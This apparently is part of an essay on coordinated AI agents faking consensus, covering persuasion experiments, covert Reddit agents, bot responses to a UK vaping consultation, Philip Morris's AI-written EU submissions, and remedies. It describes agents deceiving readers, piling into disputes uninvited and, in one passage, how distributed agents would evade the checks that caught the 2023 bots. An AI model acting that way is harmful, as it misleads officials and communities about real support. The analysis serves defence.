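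Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suspect that facing five agents felt like bullying, which made some people resist. The share of people who reported pressure to agree rose from 3 per cent with one agent to 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five, though the last figure represents only six people. The share who found the opposing arguments convincing showed no trend. The extra agents therefore seem to have influenced people by making them feel outnumbered. The evidence is thin, since the number of agents affected opinion change on only one of the two topics.

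In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. The third began like the second, but the two supporters switched sides late in the conversation, one after the other.

On factual questions, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most. The changes were 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than in the gradual condition, which is a large difference for this kind of study, but the measure counted changes in either direction, including people who became more opposed to the agents' view. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Agents that switched sides one by one left people more confident by the end than a lone dissenter did, as if people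 took each switch as new evidence.

Some participants noticed when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, inferred that the agents were working together, and became surer of their original view. A thread of near-identical comments could therefore backfire. Agents that vary their wording would avoid this problem, even though their judgments would be no more independent.

In both experiments, agents talked to people directly, whereas most readers of a public thread just scroll past. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports an experiment closer to scrolling, in which 391 people read three messages from peers on universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs. Their positions barely changed overall, and any shifts tended to be towards the middle.

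Agents may have more influence over how a group does things than over what its members believe. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), adding agents to groups of people changed which conventions the groups settled on, even though the agents had no special role. The effect didn't grow steadily with the number of agents, so testing one person with one agent would not have predicted it.

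Evidence from live sites is scarce, partly for ethical reasons. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 comments that researchers' covert agents posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The analysis covers the agents' tactics, so it can't show how many readers they persuaded. No one has yet measured the effect of agents supporting each other on a real site.

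### A consultation with 90,835 suspect responses

Support can also matter without persuading anyone, if someone in authority counts it. The clearest case is the UK government's consultation on smoking and youth vaping, held from 12 October to 6 December 2023, which asked about restricting disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises a study of the consultation that Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.

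The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) drew 118,756 responses, and the health department judged 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, to be the work of bots. It reached this judgement because the data did not fit the route a person filling in the form by hand would have taken through the questions, and because many responses were duplicates that arrived at high speed from a small number of internet addresses.

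Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the study's flagged responses answered only three questions, and none contained written comments. More than 99.9 per cent of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposables. Without them, 79.6 per cent of respondents supported restrictions, but with every response included, 81.3 per cent would have appeared to disagree with restrictions.

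Far fewer fake responses would have reversed the apparent majority. If all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question, about 22,200 supported restrictions, so roughly 16,500 fake objections would have been enough to put supporters in the minority. Whoever sent the fake responses submitted more than five times that many, which made them easier to spot.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. The department refused their first request for the data because of cost and a narrower one under legal exemptions, then released a summary and the content of the flagged responses. This is slightly awkward because the department that had proposed the restrictions also decided which objections to exclude. But the classification is very probably right, since 90,833 people would hardly all answer only the same three questions.

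The department left the flagged responses out of its analysis, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had missed them. Consultation responses don't bind ministers, who had already proposed the restrictions, but the government cited strong public support when it announced its decision.

The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology they used, and a simple script could have ticked the three boxes. The study doesn't identify a sponsor either, though Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign. So the case is evidence about what happens when officials count responses, not about AI agents. Twenty agents on twenty home computers would each have a different internet address and could fill in the whole form in the right order, so checking for the signs that exposed the 2023 responses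 wouldn't detect them.

### Real people, one tool

A consultation on EU tobacco rules in 2026 came closer to that. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with a code that linked to an AI writing tool. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, users answered a few multiple-choice questions, and the tool could then write a first-person statement for them to send to the European Commission. Dutch journalists ran about 65,000 responses through a program that detects AI writing. It flagged about 30 per cent of them overall and 71 per cent of those from the Netherlands. The program can't show whose ideas the responses express or whether the senders agreed with them.

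The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) puts the share at 35 per cent and attributes nearly all of it to the company's tool. The committee is a French campaign group that takes a side in the argument, but its details about the tool are specific. Only one of the eleven concerns that users could select favoured stricter rules, and in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't chosen. The campaign mentioned Philip Morris only in small print.

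The company called this "a legitimate contribution" to democracy and denied steering anyone. The company is right that real people pressed the button. The Critic, a British opinion magazine, similarly defends responses to another EU consultation, on nicotine taxes. It says sharing a link and suggesting what to write are normal, and cites a 2021 consultation on corporate governance in which 99.9 per cent of 473,461 responses came through copy-and-paste forms from campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth.

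That is a good argument against treating the senders as fakes, and it applies to agents whose owners mean what their agents say. But thousands of responses from one form don't amount to thousands of separate arguments. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses.

### How worried to be

In a 2026 *Science* paper on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated agents could fake a grassroots consensus. DiResta acknowledged in October 2026 that AI can make foreign influence campaigns larger and better, but noted that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

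These positions are compatible because one is about what swarms could do and the other is about what anyone has measured. The experiments so far suggest that a few agreeing agents can shift some people's views in a laboratory chat, mostly on factual questions, and that ordinary reading shifts them much less. The Israeli company IntelEye, which ran agents on about 1,000 bought accounts, reported little success in boosting engagement.

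Counts of support look easier to distort than people's opinions. It would be hard to change 16,500 people's opinions about vapes but easy to add 16,500 ticks to a form, and an official or maintainer who relies on the total can't tell which happened. It therefore makes sense to judge remedies first by whether they make counts more trustworthy.

### Hiding early votes and replies

The direct remedy for copying is to hide what others have posted. For the first day of a dispute, a platform could hide vote totals and let each account see other comments only after posting its own. The platform would have to apply the same restrictions to the interface that agents' software uses, or they would affect only people.

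First comments written blind would also show the platform how many accounts favour each side before anyone influences them. A blind replay is meant to reconstruct this baseline afterwards, but it does not use the real agents with their personas and notes.

Hiding comments and votes for a day would make that day's discussion worse. People would repeat points they couldn't see others had already made, and a false claim would stand unanswered. Users also couldn't correct unfair down-votes, as they did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. For an urgent security problem, the delay would be unacceptable.

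This remedy is meant to prevent accidental copying. Agents can get round it by reading the thread from a second account or finding the argument on somebody's blog, but an agent that copies by accident won't do either. Lee and Lee suggest a milder version for chat systems, which is to delay only the signals that show how many agents agree.

### Counting fewer voices

When agents agree because they share a starting point, hiding comments doesn't help, and the platform has to change how it counts votes. The simplest rule is one vote per owner. On Moltbook, where the average owner had 88 agents, that rule alone would have greatly reduced the totals. It requires reliable ownership records, and it would still count twenty owners whose agents share a model as twenty separate votes.

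A platform could go further and apply the formula for the effective number of voices. Suppose twenty agents on one model want to merge a change and five maintainers don't. If the correlation between the agents is 0.6, they count as about 1.6 voices, so their lead of 20 to 5 becomes a deficit of 1.6 to 5. But the maintainers work together and influence each other too. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 2.8 voices, so a platform that discounted only the agents would exaggerate the maintainers' lead.

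Without measurements from live threads, a published figure such as "1.6 voices" would look far more exact than it is. It would be more honest, and nearly as helpful, for platforms to say that 17 of the 20 agents run on the same model. Operators could lie about their model, though, and switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily add a separate opinion, because models from different companies make similar mistakes.

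The more serious objection is that it's unfair to count an operator's view for less because strangers chose the same software, when elections don't discount voters who read the same newspaper. Whether this objection holds depends on what the vote is for. Votes on whether the code is faster are evidence, so a platform should discount them when they rest on the same judgment. But if the vote is meant to find out what the community wants, each person's preference should count once, however they came to it. A model's leaning isn't a person's preference, so in that case an agent's vote should count only if its operator confirms it.

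### Labels and verified owners

When agents are centrally directed, readers need to know who is behind the accounts. Experiments by Connor Desai's team suggest that readers will discount repeated sources somewhat if the repetition is obvious. An "AI" label alone doesn't make it obvious. Song and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI agents and still felt pressure from a group of them. A more useful label would show which accounts share an operator and whether a sponsor has paid for the advocacy.

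Lee and Lee propose something similar for chat systems, with cues that show whether agents share tools, memory or sources. The UK consultation required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government published a summary of their views but set them aside when it made policy. The consultation did not ask about links to the vaping industry, and Maani and Gilmore recommend explicit questions about conflicts of interest in future. A dishonest sponsor can lie in its answer, but if the platform can prove the lie, it has grounds to act that it wouldn't have from agreement alone.

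Requiring accounts to verify their owners puts people who need a pseudonym at risk, such as an employee criticising an employer or a dissident abroad. A platform could verify owners privately and show readers only that two accounts have the same owner. This protects people from other users but not from a leak or a court order, so it makes sense to ask for verification only from accounts that post without a person's approval.

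That exception would also help people who rely on software to speak because they have a disability or struggle with the forum's language. A general labelling rule would silence these people if readers ignored everything with an AI label. A person who approves each message before it goes out is, for this purpose, its author. Some operators would falsely claim to approve everything, and the platform would catch only the careless ones. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who sees no easy solution because any measure against bots also hinders genuine participants.

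### Agents that wait for an invitation

An agent that never enters a dispute uninvited can't copy others, join a campaign or add its model's lean to the total. Makers of agent software could put that rule in the default persona in place of a general instruction to have opinions. Model developers could train for it, and platforms could require it. The rule might allow an agent to answer when addressed, or to defend its own contribution once, but not to vote in or comment on other people's disputes.

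This would have a real drawback, because an uninvited agent is sometimes the only participant that has noticed a security flaw or run the benchmark. An exception for new, checkable evidence would keep most of these useful contributions. Agents could still abuse the exception, since Rathbun presented its attack as evidence too.

A better default might be enough to prevent unplanned pile-ons, which come mainly from operators who never changed the defaults. It would not stop deliberate campaigns, because their operators can edit the persona or download a model without safeguards, as the Iranian and Chinese campaigns did. Changing the default is probably the easiest of these remedies to try.

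### What is already in force

Few existing rules address agents that agree with each other. Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn off pull requests for a project or accept them only from collaborators. Maintainers can also temporarily limit who may comment. These controls don't require anyone to identify an agent, but they also shut out people the maintainers don't know, including the beginners for whom Shambaugh had reserved the matplotlib issue.

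X's rules on automated engagement and Reddit's rules on automated voting could already apply to some agents that join disputes on their own. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, set a broader rule in December 2022 when it banned AI-generated answers, whoever posted them.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The second duty doesn't cover purely personal use, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hobbyist's agent. Neither duty requires a label to name the model, operator or sponsor,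 so agents that share any of these could comply fully and still appear independent.

American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence an election, so it does not cover a fight over a pull request. Maine's 2025 chatbot law covers trade and commerce.

### Who answers for an effect nobody intended

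An operator should answer for what their own agent posts, including any defamation of a maintainer, whether or not they read it first. GitHub's terms have long required a machine account to have a human owner who accepts the terms and is responsible for what the account does.

That principle doesn't settle the case of twenty polite comments from twenty owners. No single comment is wrong, and no operator can correct the misleading impression of support alone. If one withdraws, the apparent support falls from 20 to 19, but the effective number of voices stays at about 1.6, assuming a correlation of 0.6. Blaming each operator for a twentieth of the misleading impression would be odd, especially if none of them could have known about the others.

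Responsibility for the combined effect is better assigned to whoever can see and change it. The platform decides how to rank comments and what its totals include. The software maker writes the default persona and sets the timers, and the model developer shapes the leaning that all the agents share. Moltbook is an easy case because the company told agents in its own checklist to upvote generously, so it can hardly treat the resulting upvotes as its users' doing.

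Making platforms responsible could push them to ban agents altogether, which would be the safest option legally but the worst for people who depend on agents. A narrower duty would reduce that risk. Platforms could be required to disclose how many operators are behind a total and to correct it once someone shows it is misleading, without having to guarantee that every opinion is independent.

The people who use the total also have a responsibility. Matplotlib's maintainers could test a speed-up without counting who supported it. Officials who run a consultation can read the arguments and check the evidence, and they can commission a representative survey if they need to know what the public thinks.
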